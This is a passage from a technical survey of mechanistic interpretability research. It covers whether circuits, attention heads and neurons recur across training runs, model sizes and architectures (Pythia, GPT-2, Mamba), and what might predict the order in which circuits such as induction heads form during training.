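| The same formula for the scores | It depends on attention and width, and on whether one measures a single circle or the whole output |
| The same shape in the first layer | Clock and Pizza networks match, but networks that keep a and b separate do not |
| Neurons that each follow one frequency and together narrow down the answer | Yes, in most of the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
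| The right answers | Yes, in every network that learned the task |

Strong universality requires the first row. Modulo 59 there are 29 different frequencies, so two networks that each pick four at random have a 53% chance of sharing none. This variation matters less than it seems, because when the modulus is prime, renumbering the inputs turns any circle into any other. A catalogue could therefore have one entry for these circles, with frequency as a variable, just as it could have one entry for curve detectors, with angle as a variable.

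Descriptions further down the table make agreement easier to find but are less informative. "Combines the two inputs and picks the answer with the highest score" fits every network that solves the task, including one that has memorised all the sums. McCracken and colleagues' definition of approximate cosets is somewhat permissive too. It counts any run of neighbouring numbers on a circle, whatever its length, so any neuron that follows a wave qualifies automatically. The researchers say their proof is short because the definition is so powerful. The testable parts of their account are the claims that most neurons follow a single frequency and that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically. The networks that use all n/2 frequencies break the second claim, so the account does rule something out.

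The right level also depends on what someone wants to predict. The broad account is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will use for a larger modulus, but not to predict what happens when only one circle remains. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the Pizza network with one circle failed completely at particular differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Both networks got every sum right when intact, so comparing their answers would not have revealed this contrast.

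## Are language-model circuits the same across training runs, sizes and architectures?

Researchers can work out nearly everything that a small network for modular addition does, but nobody can do this for a whole language model. Comparisons between language models therefore rely on partial measures, such as whether two models have the same kinds of attention head, whether those heads attend to the same tokens, or whether their neurons respond to the same text. The answer also depends on whether the models differ only in their random seed or also in their size, training text or architecture.

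### Larger models and longer training

Pythia is a family of open language models that vary in size but share one design and one training corpus. The developers saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of each model during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used these checkpoints to trace circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The study covered four tasks: IOI, greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the network's connections with a refined version of edge attribution patching, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

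Models of different sizes learned each task after seeing about the same amount of text, and the heads behind two of the tasks, IOI and greater-than, also appeared at similar times. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterward. Successor heads formed at around the same time. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned IOI. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion were about as slow as the one with 160 million.

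The kinds of attention head lasted longer during training than the roles of individual heads. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its role towards the end of training, just as L11H0 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also stayed the same by measuring how much each step of the IOI circuit depended on the expected kind of head. For example, if ablating every component that feeds the name movers lowers the correct name's lead by 2, and ablating only the inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2, the inhibition heads account for 60% of that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift sharply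 when heads changed roles. The researchers identified the relevant heads afresh at each checkpoint, so the result is about kinds of head rather than individual heads. The shares would still have been low if a model had switched to another algorithm.

Some details did vary. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia with IOI because they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the correct name. A catalogue entry for copy suppression would therefore have to describe what the heads do rather than whether they help on a given task, since that can differ between models.

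Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of heads and MLP layers in its circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so only the greater-than result is significant. The largest of these models also has about 20 times as many heads as the smallest, so a circuit with more parts may not take up a larger share of the network.

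Tigges and colleagues suggest that the models learn skills at similar times because they learn the most frequently useful ones first. If so, the shared corpus could explain much of the agreement, and models trained on other text might learn skills at different times.

A larger model may also contain more general versions of a part. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, two heads in the third layer attended strongly from "lamb" to the word that determined its meaning. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head attended to "of" instead, so it was mostly a previous-token head. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither was reliable when the clue was a verb or another noun. Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clue in all these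 cases. Ablating the chosen heads did about 30 times as much damage in the small model, perhaps because the larger one has 16 times as many heads to share the task.

### Training the same design again

A new random seed is the smallest change a researcher can make to a training run, so it shows how much agreement to expect at best. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models, using 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers and five for each version of GPT-2 small.

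Heads have no fixed order within a layer, so head 3 in one run may correspond to head 7 in another. The researchers therefore looked for each head's best match:

1. Run the same 100 prompts through two models and record every head's attention weights as a grid, with one row for each token that does the attending.
2. Compare a head from the first model with each head in the same layer of the second, by taking the cosine similarity of their grids and averaging over the prompts.
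3. Keep the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat this with every other training run and average the results.

The result is the head's stability score:

stability(h) = average over other runs of [maximum over heads j in the same layer of (average similarity of h and j over prompts)]

A score of 1 means every run has a head with the same attention pattern. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

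These numbers need careful interpretation because short prompts can make unlike heads look similar. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token have the same attention pattern for the first two tokens of any prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in both heads the second token attends to the first. With n tokens, the cosine similarity of their attention grids is therefore 2/n, which is 0.4 for a prompt of five tokens and 0.04 for one of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions in longer prompts, but the overlap between unlike heads on short prompts may also contribute.

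Heads in early and late layers tend to resemble others in their own layer, which makes a match easy to find. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, so some of the dip may also reflect specialisation. This is still a problem for a catalogue, because specialised heads are the most important ones to recognise.

The paper reports that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers. The evidence is that the correlation, within each layer, between a head's stability and the damage from ablating it became more negative with depth. The correlation was small and noisy, so the claim is tentative.

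The choice of optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, has a clearer effect. AdamW is a version of the common Adam optimizer that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. With AdamW, heads were considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in every model without MLP layers, and the models predicted text about equally well. Layers with larger query weights were generally less stable, which fits the idea that unchecked weight growth makes runs diverge. Two teams could therefore get more similar circuits by choosing a different optimizer.

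Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the stream with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, so the stream and head scores are not directly comparable. But the finding fits the Pythia results, in which performance stayed the same while heads changed roles.

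The stability score measures only where a head attends. Two heads with identical attention can copy different information, and heads that do the same job can differ somewhat in attention. The smaller models were also trained on only 2 billion tokens and GPT-2 small on 9 billion, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. Some of Pythia's heads changed roles long after 9 billion tokens, and nobody has measured whether longer training would make these runs more similar.

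### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded activity over 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activity had the highest correlation with it. Some correlation arises by chance, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons from each layer and subtracted the result:

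excess correlation = (best correlation with a real neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess, meaning its average best match minus that of random mixtures, was above 0.5. A neuron with an average best match of 0.8, against 0.2 for random mixtures, would pass with an excess of 0.6. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

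Most universal neurons were easy to interpret and fell into a few families. Neurons in the most common family each respond to a particular word or word fragment. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical property such as the plural, or a topic such as Japan.

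The overall layout was more consistent across models than the individual neurons were. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens, such as years, become more common from about the middle layer onward. Near the end, neurons that lower the logits of such a group become more common. All five seeds followed this pattern, as did five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The late features that lower the logit of a likely token in attribution graphs of Claude Haiku 3.5 may belong to the same final stage.

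Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the neurons of five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Neurons were least persistent in the early-to-middle layers and most persistent in the last two. The share depends heavily on the threshold used to count a neuron as universal, and at 300,000 steps it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

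Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero. Taken at face value, this means that about 95% of GPT-2 small's neurons have little effect on its predictions. Zeroing had by far the largest effect in the first layer, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the first MLP layer matters more than any other. Setting neurons to zero can exaggerate their importance, so the experiment is worth repeating with neurons set to their average values before concluding that the shared neurons are the core of the model.

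### When a head forms, and where

Each of the smaller Pythia sizes comes in nine versions with different seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied previous-token heads in all nine versions of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott scored each head by its average attention from each token to the one before it, over a set of English stories.

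In every model, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the seeds and sizes accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher level. However, Trott used only 16 checkpoints, few of them near the time the heads form, so two heads that formed a few hundred steps apart could look simultaneous.

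The location varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the heads formed in the third layer in some seeds and in the fourth in others. Rivière and Trott found the same split when they looked for the head that attends most to the clue to an ambiguous word's meaning, in phrases such as "marinated lamb". That head was in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth in the rest, though its attention always changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The two findings are probably not independent, because the clue comes immediately before the ambiguous word in those phrases, so a previous-token head would score highly on both tests.

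### Models without attention heads

Changing the architecture is a harder test, because some architectures, such as Mamba, have no attention heads to compare. Each Mamba layer has a running state that it updates at every token, and a small convolution that mixes the current token with the three before it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M, which was trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer.

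They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each feature in Pythia, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens had the highest correlation with it. To judge the result, they ran the same comparison between two Pythia models with different seeds, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on one Pythia model:

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
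|---|---|
| Two sets of autoencoders, one Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia neurons and Mamba neurons | Almost zero |

Most of the mismatch came from the autoencoders, since two sets trained on the same model already scored 0.19 below a perfect 1. Changing the seed lowered the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.02 more. The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia. Each Pythia feature therefore had 589,824 possible partners in Mamba but only 294,912 in the other Pythia model, and a larger pool gives a better chance of a good match. The researchers report that matching in the opposite direction did not change their conclusion. They also got similar results with RWKV, another design without standard attention.

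The best-matched features, with correlations close to 1, were typically simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a word ending or a punctuation mark. Two models with the same tokenizer would both be expected to represent these. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because both models represented the theme but their features responded most strongly to different examples of it. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. The average correlation therefore reflects shared vocabulary more than shared ideas.

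Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one near layer 6 of Mamba's 24.

The researchers then looked for Mamba's induction circuit by patching. In the text A B C D E A, a transformer records at B that A came before it, and the induction head at the final A attends to B. In Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines A and B only when the model reaches C, and writes the pair into the running state. The model can then retrieve B at the final A. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this one-token delay the off-by-one motif. They also saw signs of it in the IOI task, but don't know why it forms. Both circuits store what followed each token, but Mamba's does so without attention heads. The comparison is qualitative, with no automated measure of how similar the circuits are.

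Different transformers also share features. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* cites *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) for finding significant alignment between the features of different language models.

### What, where and how

The comparisons so far mostly involve models with the same training text. Wilam compared two code models that different companies trained separately, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that use it normally and others where its keyword appears only in a comment, a string or a name. The measure was the share of neurons that respond to the construct but not to the bare keyword:

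concept fraction = (neurons active for the construct but not for the bare keyword) / (all neurons active for the construct)

If 100 neurons are active for a loop and 70 of them are also active for the word "for" in a comment, the fraction is 0.3. The constructs ranked similarly in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust.

The fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 but around layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32, in both programming languages. The circuits also grew differently. For a group of simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12. Wilam concludes that models are similar in what gets its own circuitry but differ in where it is and how it builds up.

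The division is useful, but the evidence for each part is uneven. Wilam attributes the ranking to ambiguous keywords getting a lower fraction, and any model would encounter that ambiguity because it is a property of the language. For the other two questions, Wilam counted a neuron as active if its absolute value exceeded 0.5, and used this cut-off in both models and at every layer. If one model's activations are larger at some depths, the same cut-off would make its circuits seem to start there. Wilam tested the effect of ablation only on Python in Qwen, where four of seven constructs clearly passed.

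The difference in location also seems to contradict the matching depths in Pythia and Mamba, but those models shared a corpus, while the code models differed in both training data and design. Wilam can't separate the effects of the two. The studies also measured different things. Two models could both represent loops throughout their layers and still differ in where the signal stands out most from the bare keyword.

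Other comparisons of separately developed models are similarly mixed. Kisako and colleagues grouped tasks in each of five models by how well one task's circuit could perform another. The groupings agreed moderately across models, and not noticeably more between models of the same family or similar size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters and found that different architectures used different mechanisms for tasks that combine simpler operations. Its companion study, however, found that induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3–2% of training tokens in all three models it covered.

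*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* warns that if the mechanisms diverge just as much in the largest models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. It suggests looking for regularities within classes of models instead. For example, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP components, may build these circuits on previous-token heads, but this hypothesis is based on a single model, OLMoE.

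### Which kind of sameness?

Trott argues that "the same circuit" can mean at least five things, and these help to explain why the studies seem to disagree:

| Kind of match | Question | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do both models have a part that does this job? | Usually, for simple kinds of head |
| Developmental | Does it form at the same point in training? | Yes within Pythia, as far as the checkpoints show |
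| Positional | Is it in the same place? | Often at a similar depth, but the layer can change with the seed, and the two code models differ widely |
| Relational | Does it connect to the same kinds of part? | Yes for IOI across Pythia sizes; Mamba's induction circuit does a similar job with other parts |
| Configurational | Do its weights or activations have the same geometry? | Hardly tested, though Clock and Pizza networks form the same disc on modular addition |

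Trott treats a functional match as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and other kinds of match as extra evidence. By this standard, a previous-token head can count as the same circuit even if it moves between layers 3 and 4. Researchers still need to test function directly, because a head's attention pattern is only a clue to its function. Balogh's L3H0 and Quirke's time-arithmetic heads both looked right until a better control ruled them out.

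The Pythia study and the head-stability study are therefore compatible. The first measured whether some set of heads carries out each step of an algorithm, and the second measured whether particular heads attend to the same places. But the two studies have not yet examined the same circuit. In GPT-2 small, the induction and inhibition heads of the IOI circuit are between 50% and 75% of the way through the network, in the range where Bali and colleagues found the least stable layers. Either every seed develops inhibition heads whose attention patterns differ in detail, or some seeds solve the task without them.

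Pythia's released seeds would allow a direct test. The 70-million-parameter model never learns IOI, but the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models do, and each has nine seeds. A researcher could trace the circuit in all 18 models, then patch the position signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. If the patch changes the answer in the same way in every model, the models share this step even if different heads perform it.

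## Is there a rule that predicts which circuits form, and in what order?

The Pythia models develop the same kinds of attention head at similar points in training, so something besides the random starting weights seems to set the order. If researchers knew the rule behind that order, they might be able to describe a circuit before anyone found it, as Mendeleev did with elements. They have looked for the rule in how circuits depend on one another, how useful each circuit is, lists of what a network can compute, and maps of how networks develop.

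### Circuits that need other circuits

Olah suggests that training can reach complicated circuits only after forming simpler ones, but calls the idea extremely speculative. Induction heads are the clearest test case because each one relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it came up again, but worse at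 predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One-layer models showed no such change.

The dependency gave Olsson and colleagues something to predict. They altered the design so that each head could mix the keys of neighbouring tokens:

key used at position j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1)

Each head learns its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1. In the text A B ... A, the key at B can now include information about the A before it, so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply it. If one-layer models had been held back by the lack of an earlier layer, they should now improve abruptly, and deeper models should improve sooner. Both predictions held, but they concerned a circuit that researchers had described a year earlier. For large models, the link between induction heads and better use of context was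 still only a correlation, based on as few as 15 checkpoints.

### Why circuits form suddenly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* studies a two-layer model trained on a matching task. The model saw two labeled images and had to label a third from one of the same two classes. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, and then its accuracy jumped. The researchers repeated the training with some steps of the circuit "clamped", supplying the correct values for those steps from the start and leaving the model to learn the rest.

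Giving the network perfect attention to the previous token made little difference, but giving it everything the first layer contributes shortened the jump from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. The researchers identified three parts to learn: marking each token with the one before it, matching the query to that mark, and copying the label to the output. When only one part was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, without a jump.

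Their toy model explains why parts that learn smoothly alone can produce a jump together. Suppose the circuit's output is a × b × c and the target is 1. Training then raises a at a rate of (1 − abc) × bc. If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Each part therefore improves very slowly until the others have grown.

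Changing the data delayed the induction head by delaying one of its parts. More image classes delayed learning of the matching step, and more labels delayed learning of the copying step. Someone who knows the parts can therefore guess which changes to the data will delay an induction head.

These are dependencies within a circuit, but Olah's graph needs dependencies between circuits. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that an induction head may need only its own parts to form. The paper reduces a small transformer to 19 parameters, three of which make up the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed at least as quickly as with all 19.

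### Two circuits that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a more complicated relationship between two circuits. They used a similar matching task but kept each class's label fixed throughout training. The model could either compare the images in its context or memorize each class's label and pick it from the two labels offered. It first learned to compare, then gradually switched to memory. During the switch, the second-layer heads barely changed, while the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

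When the researchers trained a model on data where only comparing worked, it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second-layer weights from the end of the earlier run, it learned quickly. So the strategy that won in the end had supplied parts for the one that appeared first, which a graph with arrows from simple circuits to complicated ones would not show. In a run where only memory worked, second-layer weights from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences helped a new model learn to compare, but earlier and later weights did not.

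Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of the competition between the two strategies. It implied that comparing would last if it eventually did the task as well as memory. When they made comparing easier by using the same image in the example and the question, it lasted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. This is another successful prediction about a known circuit, in this case about whether it survives.

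### Counting the missing parts

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes a formula for the wait. A circuit forms when its last missing parts fall into place together, and the expected wait grows with the number of missing parts K:

waiting time ∝ e^(βK)

In small transformers, a five-part circuit with three parts missing took about as long to form as a three-part circuit with all three missing (the ratio was 1.19–1.37). Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models and used them to predict when induction heads would form in six held-out models, based on the strength of their previous-token heads. The median error was 5%, and other definitions of when the heads formed gave errors of 4.4–13.0%. This method predicts when a known circuit will form, but not the existence of new ones.

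The constant β measures how much each missing part lengthens the wait. In one of Dong's toy tasks it was 1.75, so each missing part multiplied the wait by about 5.8. In the Pythia clock it was about 0.23, which multiplies the wait by only 1.26. Dong attributes the difference to real circuits forming in stages, with parts that are useful by themselves arriving early. If so, the number of parts does little to predict a real circuit's place in the order.

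Developers may still be able to use dependencies to speed up training. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit for binding, matching and moving information formed sooner when the data for its prerequisites came first. Starting with a short phase of selected data gave an advantage that lasted through 100 billion tokens, even though the full training set was the same.

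### Do composite skills follow their components?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on behaviour, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which combines a grammatical change with capitalisation. It recorded when ten models from several families first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but the agreement fell substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score.

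The composite task emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 comparisons, before one of them in 19, and before both in three. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart and ties counted as successes.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of held-out composite tasks by comparing each task's function vector with those of tasks whose curves they knew. The predictions accounted for 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the method takes the vector from prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how a skill developed but can't forecast a skill that the model lacks.

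Circuits can also form in a regular order without one needing the other. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models go through a stage of preferring the wrong name in the IOI task. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the right name the higher logit only 31.7% of the time, though its general text prediction was still improving. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, but the head that lowers that name's logit in the finished model gave the name less than 1% of its attention. The dip recurred in nine more runs that varied the seed, the starting weights or the order of the data.

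Dahiya and Blondin then moved the suppressing head's finished weights into the early models. In three sizes of Pythia, this recovered 35–68% of the improvement that full training would bring, so the early network could already use much of what the head does. One plausible reason the head forms late is that suppressing copies helps little until the model makes many bad copies.

### Learning the most useful skills first

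As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain both with three assumptions:

1. What a network learns comes in discrete units, called quanta, and it has either learned a unit or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order.
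3. How often each quantum helps follows a power law. The k-th most useful one helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose each token needs one quantum, and the loss is b if the network lacks it and a if it has it. After the network has learned the first n quanta, the average loss is

loss = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that need a quantum beyond the n-th)

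That share is a constant times the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k above n. The sum is approximately n^−α / α, so the excess loss, meaning the loss minus its minimum a, falls as n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and its excess loss falls as N^−α.

Excess loss falls with a different exponent when measured against training steps. If a quantum that is half as common takes twice as long to learn, the n-th quantum takes a number of steps proportional to n^(α+1), so after S steps the excess loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, for example, learning ten times as many quanta would cut the excess loss to a tenth but take 100 times as many steps.

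Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to satisfy the assumptions, with 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the discrete tasks into the data.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta in a small Pythia language model by taking 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouping those that would push its weights in similar directions during training. One group contained continuations of numbered sequences, a task that overlaps with what successor heads do. The loss of the Pythia models fell with model size as a power law with exponent α = 0.083, which implies that group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −1.24, with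 an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

The two slopes look close but have very different consequences. At α = 0.083, a model needs about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its excess loss, compared with 18 times as many at α = 0.24, the value the measured slope implies. A test that can't distinguish between these two values gives the theory little support.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the measured scaling exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In the paper's rival Domino model, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time, so the two exponents are equal. Both models also imply that increasing network size brings no improvement if skill frequencies fall exactly in proportion to 1/k, which disagrees with observation.

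Michaud and colleagues see other weaknesses in their theory. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than one, so either a typical token depends on many quanta or learning may not be discrete at all. They treat quanta as independent, though they suspect a graph of dependencies would be more realistic. They also suggest that someone could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help in the training text. They did not make such a forecast, which would require describing the skill first.

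### Usefulness and the induction head

For a single circuit, researchers can control usefulness directly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they set two quantities. Frequency is how often a token A comes up again after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and the fitted boundary was

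reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

For an induction circuit to form, induction has to be right about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens offer a chance to use it, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. A rule based only on how often a circuit gives the right answer would not capture this difference, because 10% frequency with 30% reliability produces as many correct repeats as 30% frequency with 10% reliability.

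Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for when the heads start to form in ordinary text, where B is the number of texts in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each text:

tokens before induction heads form = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For steps with 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The model's size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, but the constants come from a regression on observed runs, so the correlation measures how well the formula fits existing runs more than how well it predicts new ones. Anyone can apply the formula before starting a new run, but only to induction heads.

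### Everything a network could compute

A table could instead start from mathematics and list every possible circuit. This works for simple neurons that output 1 if their total input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A circuit of such neurons computes a Boolean function, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination of 0s and 1s in its inputs. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations, so there are 2^(2^n) functions.

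Many of these functions are the same apart from labelling. With two inputs there are 16, of which two ignore both inputs, four copy or reverse one input, eight work like AND and two work like XOR. OR belongs with AND, because swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and the output turns one into the other. This leaves four types, and the count rises quickly with more inputs:

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Types, ignoring the order of inputs and swaps of 0 and 1 |
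|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 222 |

Such a list has stable entries and a natural order, from functions that a single neuron can compute, such as AND, to those that need more than one, such as XOR. In that respect it is more like chemistry's table than anything researchers have found inside trained networks. But every entry can be worked out mathematically in advance, so there are no gaps to fill, and the list doesn't indicate which entries a network will learn from its data.

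The operations of RASP, the programming language for transformers, and the list of representations for combining reorderings also describe what a network could use, but don't predict which of them training will produce. Mathematics is better at ruling circuits out. For example, it rules out induction in a one-layer transformer of ordinary size.

### Maps of development

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped a small language model at several points in its training and looked for changes they couldn't explain, without starting from a theory of what should form. The model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLP layers.

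For each token in its context, the researchers calculated 16 numbers, one per head, called susceptibilities. They made many small random changes to a head's weights, favouring changes that did little overall damage, and compared two effects:

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss, rise in this token's loss beyond the overall rise)

The number is negative if changes that hurt the model in general hurt this prediction especially, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. A positive number suggests that the head works against it. The program UMAP then drew all the tokens on a flat map, placing those with similar sets of numbers close together.

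Early in training the map was long and thin, because tokens differed mainly in whether the heads as a whole supported or opposed them. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 it thickened as tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved towards one side. Earlier measurements of the same model had shown the induction circuit forming in this period, so the map recovered a known circuit.

It also showed, unexpectedly, that spaces following other spaces separated from the rest and later formed a "spacing fin", ordered by how many spaces came before. The researchers concluded that the model develops some way of counting spaces. They don't know how it works, and it may be spread across many heads.

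Of these approaches, this one comes closest to finding a new entry before anyone understood it. But the structure was already in the network when the researchers drew the map, so they detected it rather than predicted it. They repeated the work on three more seeds and found similar maps, with the same kinds of token in the same regions, although different heads performed the functions.

Given this agreement, a researcher could use the four maps to predict when a fifth seed will develop its spacing fin before training it, at least for this design. A different tokenizer would be a harder test, because the one in this study often turns each space into a separate token, which may be why counting spaces was useful to learn.
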